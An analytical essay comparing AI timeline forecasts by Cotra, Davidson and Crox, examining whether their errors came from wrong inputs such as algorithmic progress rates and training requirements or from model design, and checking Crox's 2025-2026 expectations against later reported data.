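Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP for AI able to do every cognitive task is about 30 times Cotra's middle value, but his definition is more demanding than hers. The requirement in the interactive version of his model is based on 2022 algorithms, while the one in his written account is based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the choice of base year changes the requirement ninefold, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

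He estimated the gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% of tasks by combining seven kinds of evidence, including how AI systems in different fields improve with size and how animals' behavior varies with brain size. His model adds two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20% of tasks, for a total of six from 1% to 100%.

### What today's systems rule out

If a model trained with a known amount of effective compute isn't transformative, transformative AI probably requires more than that. Cotra applied this argument to AlphaStar in 2020. She set the probability that the requirement was below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to about zero, and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher values. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million, and she reasoned that companies would already have spent much more if a somewhat larger run could produce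 a transformative model. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

The same argument is stronger with Grok 4, but the result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Grok 4's effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median. If it improves by 30% a year, as Cotra expected, the figure is about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below that median.

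Even the stronger version wouldn't change her distribution much. If it removed all of the lifetime anchor and a quarter of the short-horizon one, which together hold 10% of the probability, the new median would be at the 55th percentile of the old distribution. This would also raise the computation requirement and make the forecast date later, so this kind of evidence can't explain why forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner.

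The limit also isn't strict. A developer might have achieved more with the same computation by training on different problems, and Cotra allows researchers two to five years to find a suitable design for her requirement to hold. A model's largest economic effects could also come years after its training.

### An estimate from partial automation

Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model used recent systems in another way. If AI can already do a small share of tasks, and we know how much more effective compute it takes to get from that share to 100%, we can calculate the requirement directly.

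He estimated that the best models of late 2024 had an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%. If every doubling of the share up to 20% takes the same multiple of effective compute, going from 1% to 2.5% takes a factor of about four. The remaining gap is then 10⁶ ÷ 4, or 250,000:

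10²⁷ × 250,000 = 2.5 × 10³² FLOP

Crox's own figure is about 2 × 10³², roughly 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

None of the three inputs was measured directly. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Crox inferred them from prices, which also depend on profit margins and running costs. The 2.5% is a judgment based partly on METR's tests, in which the best systems of late 2024 roughly matched human researchers on AI engineering problems when both had about four hours. With more time, people improved much more than the AI systems did. Tests like these show that the share is above zero, but they can't distinguish 1% from 10%. The definition is also hard to apply because it weights tasks by what people earn from them. For a researcher who is paid $500,000 a year, 2.5% of the work would be worth $12,500.

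The next table repeats the calculation with other values. As in Davidson's model, a third of the gap lies between 1% and 20%.

| Share of AI research tasks automated | Gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude | Gap of 6 | Gap of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 2.5% | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 10% | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³² |

Crox used the bottom left corner for his aggressive scenario and the top right for his conservative one, and the two differ by a factor of about 45,000. The gap affects the computation required more than the share does. With a gap of six orders of magnitude, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement about 34-fold. With a share of 2.5%, widening the gap from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude raises it about 1,400-fold.

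The calculation therefore shows only that Davidson's requirement and his gap can't both be right if the systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research. Crox kept the gap and lowered the requirement. A requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with a gap of ten orders of magnitude could also explain the observation, but AI would then become useful early and take much longer to master the last tasks. Evidence from a single date can't settle which is right. Estimates of the automated share at several levels of effective compute would be more informative, because they would show how quickly the share rises.

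Crox also used a share of AI research tasks, although Davidson had defined the gap for cognitive tasks in general. AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, so the 2.5% figure may make full automation look closer than it is.

With 2020 algorithms, Crox's requirement would be about nine times higher, or 2 × 10³³ FLOP. That is between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, and she put a quarter of her weight on anchors with lower medians. Crox's estimate conflicts much more with Davidson's best guess than with Cotra's distribution.

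### Whether brain comparisons carry information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expected a new method to make such calculations irrelevant, much as no amount of money could buy an airplane in 1900 but people could build one in 1920. If deep learning wasn't going to produce human-level AI until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find something better first.

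Some of the evidence supports him. Cotra noted that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution performed in one second. If ability depended only on total computation, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She also wrote that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice. Kimi K2 has about as many parameters as a mouse brain has synapses, but its abilities have little in common with a mouse's.

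Cotra used the AlphaStar comparison to support her upper limit. Evolution was not optimized to save computation, and developers can use smaller populations and clearer measures of success. Treating evolution's total as a likely maximum only requires believing that engineers will do no worse than natural selection. Karnofsky valued the anchors for such limits and, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of, with some caveats.

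Astral Codex Ten answers the second part of the objection by arguing that no new method has replaced deep learning, and that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends in computation and efficiency. It considers models that reason at length a real change, but not one large enough to make the framework useless. It also says Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, although the reason turned out to be faster progress in deep learning.

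But the success of scaling isn't evidence for the brain comparisons, because a forecaster could have predicted that more computation would keep improving AI without knowing anything about brains. Crox's estimate hardly depends on biology. He replaced the anchors with observed systems, and animal brains are only one of the seven kinds of evidence behind the gap he took from Davidson.

The arrival of transformative AI might not settle the dispute either, because Cotra's distribution includes almost any plausible requirement. The medians of her anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between those two limits would give a median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the same as that of her medium-horizon anchor, so the detailed comparisons between the limits added little to her central estimate.

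## Wrong inputs or wrong models

In 2025, Crox lowered the training requirement in Davidson's model and replaced its growth rates with the ones Epoch AI had measured. He ran the model with each change alone and then with both. This is the closest thing available to a test of whether the old forecasts failed because of their inputs or because of the design of their models.

### Crox's rerun

Crox started from a date of about 2040 for full automation, when AI can do all the work that people were paid for in 2020. The date varies between versions of the model. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives 2044 for its best-guess inputs and a median of 2043 from 10,000 runs with varied inputs, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. The 2040 date probably allows for AI that spends more computation on each answer, which brings Davidson's best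 guess forward by about five years.

| Change to the model | Full automation | Years earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 2040 | |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 | 5 |
| Training requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 | 8 |
| Both | late 2028 | 11 |

The two effects overlap, since separately they account for five and eight years of an eleven-year change. Correcting the growth rates accounts for five years if done first, but only three if done after lowering the training requirement. Crox credited the growth rates with about half of the change, near the top of that range. At least half therefore comes from the training requirement, which he inferred from a guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate.

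The rerun shows how strongly the model depends on two of its inputs. It can't show how much error would remain with correct inputs, because full automation hasn't happened. The new forecast of 2028 could also be wrong.

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the approximate average of three scenarios he wrote in a spreadsheet, not the output of a model run. The scenarios reach full automation in 2027 or 2028, by the end of 2026, and around 2035. In the central scenario, he slowed the growth of computation from 2025 on because keeping the old pace beyond 2030 would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. The spreadsheet also leaves out AI's contribution to research except in the last year or so before full automation, where he added it by hand.

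### Forecast and observed growth

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten relied on Crox for his figures on the yearly growth of effective compute. He gives the forecast growth as 3.6 times and the observed growth as 10.7 times, but Crox's own figures are about 2.5 and 12 times.

Most of the disagreement about the forecast comes from the falling price of computation. In Davidson's settings for the years before wake-up, spending on the largest run grows about 1.9 times a year. Research on algorithms grows 18% a year, plus roughly 1% for population growth, and each doubling of research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency:

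1.19^1.25 ≈ 1.25

1.9 × 1.25 ≈ 2.4

That is close to Crox's 2.5, but it assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of computation. Davidson estimated that accumulated spending on hardware research had been growing about 5% a year, and that each doubling of it brought five doublings of computation per dollar:

1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28

2.4 × 1.28 ≈ 3.0

His written report gives all growth as continuous rates, which compound within the year. If the model's settings are also continuous rates, the total is 3.5, almost the same as Alexander's figure. The higher forecast is fairer to compare with the record, because the observed growth includes the effect of cheaper computation.

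The observed figures differ less. Crox and Alexander both use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. Crox combined this with fourfold yearly growth in training compute, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate from actual training runs. Alexander combined it with 3.6-fold growth, which he calculated from the components of compute growth. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's components don't multiply to its total. Spending growth of 2.6 times a year and a 35% yearly improvement in chips give 3.5, but the total he compared them with was 4.6.

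| Yearly multiple | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, before wake-up | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9–2.2 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35–1.75 |
| Training compute | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.4–2.8 | 3.6–4.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.25–1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.0–3.5 | 10.7–14 |

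Alexander's figure of 3.6 matches Cotra's forecast up to 2025 but not for later years, when she expected spending to slow. By his figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

### Whether one correction is enough

Alexander argues that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast "very close" to current expectations. He adds that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers.

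The second statement leaves out Crox's other change. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved full automation only to late 2034. Those rates include faster growth in training compute as well as in algorithms, so correcting only the algorithms would give a date between late 2034 and 2040. Davidson estimated in 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. He was probably thinking of efficiency doubling every one or two years, which is slower than the threefold yearly gain Crox used.

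The claim holds up better for Cotra's own model. With her rounded inputs, effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the middle of her distribution, in about 2044. (Her full model's median is 2052, partly because it limits how far algorithms can improve.) If efficiency triples each year and nothing else changes, effective compute reaches that level in about 2032.

At the corrected rate, algorithms would have improved more than 500,000-fold between 2020 and 2032, but the highest limit Cotra set on total improvement was 100,000-fold. With that limit, the forecast date is about 2036. With a limit of 1,000-fold, it is about 2043, hardly earlier than with her own rate, because algorithms reach the limit in just over six years and then stop improving. So correcting the rate fixes her forecast only if one also raises or removes the limits.

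A far simpler calculation shows how much the rest of Davidson's model contributes. It starts with GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2022 and multiplies effective compute by a constant factor each year until it reaches the training requirement.

| Inputs | Constant growth | Davidson's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁶ FLOP, growth of 3.5 times a year | 2042 | about 2040 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP, growth of 12 times a year | 2032 | late 2034 |
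| 2 × 10³² FLOP, growth of 3.5 times a year | 2035 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP, growth of 12 times a year | early 2029 | late 2028 |

The simple calculation comes within about three years of the full model each time, partly because two features of the full model offset each other. Its cap on the largest run's share of the world's computation slows growth, and AI's contribution to research speeds it up.

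Soon after Cotra's report appeared, the blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar point about it, arguing that a model that seems complicated can depend on one or two inputs. He thought the main one was the continued fall in the price of computation. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing, noting that the forecast for it came from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about the price of computation and right about algorithmic progress. Davidson's model depends even more on another input, the training requirement, which nobody can measure.

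### The case for wrong inputs

The strongest evidence for a parameter error is that Davidson had better numbers available and chose not to use them. He wrote that most measurements of algorithms in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years and called this conservative. Later in the same document, when estimating the time from AGI to superintelligence, he wrote that AI software was already doubling in efficiency roughly every year. In his slides, he also estimated that effective compute had been growing by about one order of magnitude a year, almost exactly the rate that followed.

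His forecast of growth without any help from AI was much slower. He expected effective compute to grow fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) just after wake-up, and later 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). Observed growth was already faster than that by 2025, although AI was not doing most of the research.

Davidson's model could also give an early date without any change to its design. In 2023 he ran it with a lower distribution of training requirements, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, for readers who thought his own was too high. This moved the median date for AGI from 2043 to 2034, which is close to many current forecasts, and gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027.

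Davidson's main addition to Cotra's approach was to let AI speed up research and economic growth. He estimated that this brought AGI forward by about six years, less than the eleven years from Crox's two combined corrections to these inputs.

One reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues instead that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her model left out the acceleration that AI itself would cause before it became transformative. That acceleration may matter most in the years ahead, but it can't explain an error in the growth rates of 2020 to 2025, because algorithms were improving about threefold a year before AI could do much of the work. Ho and colleagues estimate that they had been improving at that rate since well before Cotra's report.

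### The case for wrong models

Cotra used single values for some of her inputs, which Hobbhahn criticized in 2022 as overconfident. Alexander suggests that if she had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial and raised the probability of early dates.

Davidson's model allows a partial check, because he varied his inputs. His 10,000 runs gave a 10% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 20% chance before 2033. Cotra had an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so varying the inputs hardly changed the odds of a very early date, although his definition was more demanding than hers. Davidson also ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The training requirement came first, the effective compute gap second, and the returns to software research fourth. He listed seven inputs, and the recent rate of algorithmic progress wasn't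 one of them. Ranking the inputs by their effect on the date of AGI might have given a different order, but this kind of analysis can't reveal that an input's range is too narrow, because every run in Davidson's model used values between those he had labeled conservative and aggressive.

Crox's correction made the model's rate of algorithmic progress more accurate but left a doubtful mechanism in place. Users can't enter that rate directly, because the model calculates it from the growth of research and the returns to research. Crox kept the returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research from 18% a year to 140%, which makes algorithms improve about threefold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). No one had measured research effort growing that fast. He could have got the same result by doubling the returns to 2.5, as some users of the model prefer, and setting the growth of research to 55% a year.

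The two versions match the past equally well, and data on the growth of effective compute can't show which is right. But they give very different forecasts once AI does the research. A tenfold increase in the total research ever done makes algorithms 18 times as efficient in the first version (10^1.25) and 316 times in the second (10^2.5).

#### Reasoning models

Neither forecast has a separate input for the method behind much of the progress since late 2024. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers are strengthened. The trained model does better when it uses more computation on a question.

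Cotra's model counts only the computation used for training, while Davidson's lets extra computation at run time replace some of it. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In one of his examples, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI needs, and compensates by using 100 times as much computation to run the model. Davidson thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude.

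Davidson had seen that computation could be moved from training a model to running it. But his model treats this tradeoff as fixed, and reinforcement learning has made it more favorable over time. Crox left this improvement out of his main calculation, but noted that if the new methods had raised algorithmic progress from threefold a year to tenfold or more, events might look most like his fastest scenario.

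Alexander thinks the effect is too small to be a major cause of the model's inaccuracy, because the forecasts span so many orders of magnitude. Critics reply that the effect changed the relation between training compute and ability, which Cotra mainly relied on. OpenAI increased training compute by far less than the usual hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

How much this matters depends on whether the gain continues. It may not, because using more computation for each answer eventually costs more than hiring a person, and reinforcement learning grew quickly partly because developers had started with so little of it. If the gain was a one-time jump worth a couple of years of progress, a forecaster could correct for it by starting effective compute at a higher level. If it keeps growing faster than the gains from other methods, it needs its own growth rate, which neither model has a parameter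 for. The METR results since 2024 fit the second possibility somewhat better, because the doubling time shortened and has not clearly returned to its old value.

#### Investment

Davidson's other weak mechanism ties investment to automation. In his model, investment speeds up at "wake-up," when AI passes a threshold of automation, but the boom in chip spending started long before AI reached that threshold. He acknowledged that he had used "hacky assumptions" instead of modeling companies' incentives.

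Epoch AI later built a more detailed economic model. In *GATE* (2025), research on hardware and software raises efficiency, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further growth. The model adds a cost for expanding computing capacity too quickly, to represent construction delays and bottlenecks. But Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that with the default settings, the model immediately has 20% of world output going to AI investment. That is about 20 times the $1 trillion a year that AI capital spending was approaching in 2026. At least with those settings, the more detailed model's error is larger than the earlier one and in the opposite direction.

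#### The difficulty of easier tasks

Davidson's model also has the odd property that making only the hardest tasks harder brings wake-up forward. The cause is in the model's code, which calculates every level of automation from two numbers. It takes the seventh root of the effective compute gap, here called u, and divides the AGI requirement by powers of it:

AI for 20% of tasks = AGI requirement ÷ u⁷

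AI for 5% of tasks = AGI requirement ÷ u^9.5

AI that can do 5% of tasks therefore needs 1/u^2.5 times as much computation as AI that can do 20%. With Davidson's best guesses, u is about 3.7. A wider gap raises u, which lowers the requirement for 5% even if the requirement for 20% stays the same.

The same formula makes it hard to represent a sudden improvement in technique. If researchers found a way for models able to do 20% of tasks to do nearly all of them with hardly any more training, the gap in Davidson's model would almost disappear, but the easy tasks would become nearly as demanding as the hard ones. Wake-up would therefore come three years later, and AGI only slightly more than one year earlier. In a modified version that keeps the easy tasks as demanding as before, wake-up comes at the same time and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

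These flaws change the dates by two or three years, less than either of Crox's corrections. They matter more for anyone using the model to explore unusual scenarios. For example, Crox wanted a narrower gap for his fastest scenario, but this would have delayed AGI in the interactive model, so he did the calculation outside it.

### Whether the inputs were chosen to fit the answer

If a model has many uncertain inputs, its author can adjust them until the result looks reasonable, perhaps without noticing. A commenter on Alexander's review suggested that Cotra had done this. On this view, using the correct rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't have corrected her forecast, because she would have changed something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion in the field, and that she had attributed it mostly to further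 thought and discussion rather than new events.

Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less inclined to believe this. He said Cotra had little freedom because she had based her estimate on the only study of its kind, and her other inputs were roughly right. He added that rounding the study's figure up instead of down would still have given a date that was much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra must have had some freedom, because her update contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress.

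She could also have chosen a different result from that study. Its result for machine translation implied a gain of 3.9-fold a year, which would have made her forecast too fast instead of too slow. But not all her errors favored a late date. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, about twice the cost of the largest known run, and someone trying to reach a comfortable answer could easily have defended a lower figure. Her update also came before ChatGPT, when early dates were much less respectable than they later became. None of this rules out an unconscious bias, which would be hard to disprove with any evidence.

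In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky makes the broader charge that he believes Open Philanthropy promoted a median of 30 years or more and let it guide funding, at the expense of people who expected AI sooner. He asked for contrary evidence, and several people familiar with the organization replied. One, who had worked on the engineering of Davidson's model, said the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared. If so, the foundation produced an earlier date before public opinion changed. Another agreed that the organization's median was about 30 years around 2020, but said this had made little difference to which technical research it funded. These accounts come from people with a stake in the question, though the date of the spreadsheet would be easy to verify.

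Kannegieter, an outside reviewer of Davidson's report, also gave five separate arguments for extending its timelines. Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

### Crox's expectations for 2025 and 2026

Crox described what he expected in each year, so readers can check his corrected rerun of the forecast against data he didn't have. The table covers the rerun and his central scenario, which he called highly speculative.

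| Expectation in early 2025 | What happened by October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2025 model uses about 10 times GPT-4's training compute | GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which used about 15 times as much as GPT-4; xAI's Grok 4 used about 25 times as much |
| Leading developers' revenue rises 3- to 10-fold in 2025 | OpenAI's annualized revenue rose at least 3.3-fold |
| AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 | Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 |
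| AI can automate at least 20% by the end of 2026 | Claude led 26% in August 2026 |
| Mass layoffs in certain industries in 2026 | No widespread displacement |
| The models of 2027 train in data centers that cost about $10 billion | OpenAI's planned site in Abilene would cost about $46 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt |

By the first of the two rows on automated research, Crox's forecast was at least ten times too high, but by the second, AI passed the level he forecast for the end of 2026 several months early. The figures, from Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026), don't measure what he was forecasting.

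Crox used Davidson's definition, which counts the tasks that AI could readily take over, whether or not they have been handed over, and weights them by what people earned for them in 2020. Anthropic measures the share of its current research work that Claude leads under human supervision. The February figure may underestimate what Crox meant, because a company may take months to hand over work that AI could already do. The August figure may be too high, because work that someone still supervises is not fully automated. Current work can also include many cheap experiments that no one would have paid a person to run. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which adds uncertainty.

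OpenAI measures a level of ability instead of a share. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This fits Crox's description of 2026 fairly well, since he expected people to refine AI drafts and contribute most of the important work until 2028. But OpenAI's result can't confirm his 20%, because a system may handle several-day tasks of one kind and fail at much shorter tasks of another.

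In a small independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI may therefore be much closer to automating the programming in AI research than the judgment, a difference that a single percentage for the whole field would hide.

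So far, Crox has been less accurate about employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a substantial gap for one group, but not the mass layoffs Crox expected in some industries.

His other two scenarios have been less accurate. In the fastest, AI does every task by the end of 2026. He named a tenfold rise in revenue during 2025 as one early sign of this scenario, but OpenAI's revenue rose roughly threefold. In the slowest, each leading company spends between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year on training hardware until 2035. OpenAI's projected spending on research computation in 2025 was already above that range, at $9 billion.

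The error about data centers reveals a problem that the rerun didn't fix. Crox accepted in a later comment that his figure was probably too low. He had assumed that a single training run would take about half of a laboratory's computation budget, but GPT-4.5's training run took about 6% of OpenAI's budget in 2024. Each run is therefore easier to afford than he thought, but its cost is a poor guide to whether a company can pay for the experiments and services around it. Neither Davidson's original model nor the corrected one separates those costs from the training run, so updating the growth rates could not have shown how much companies would have to spend.
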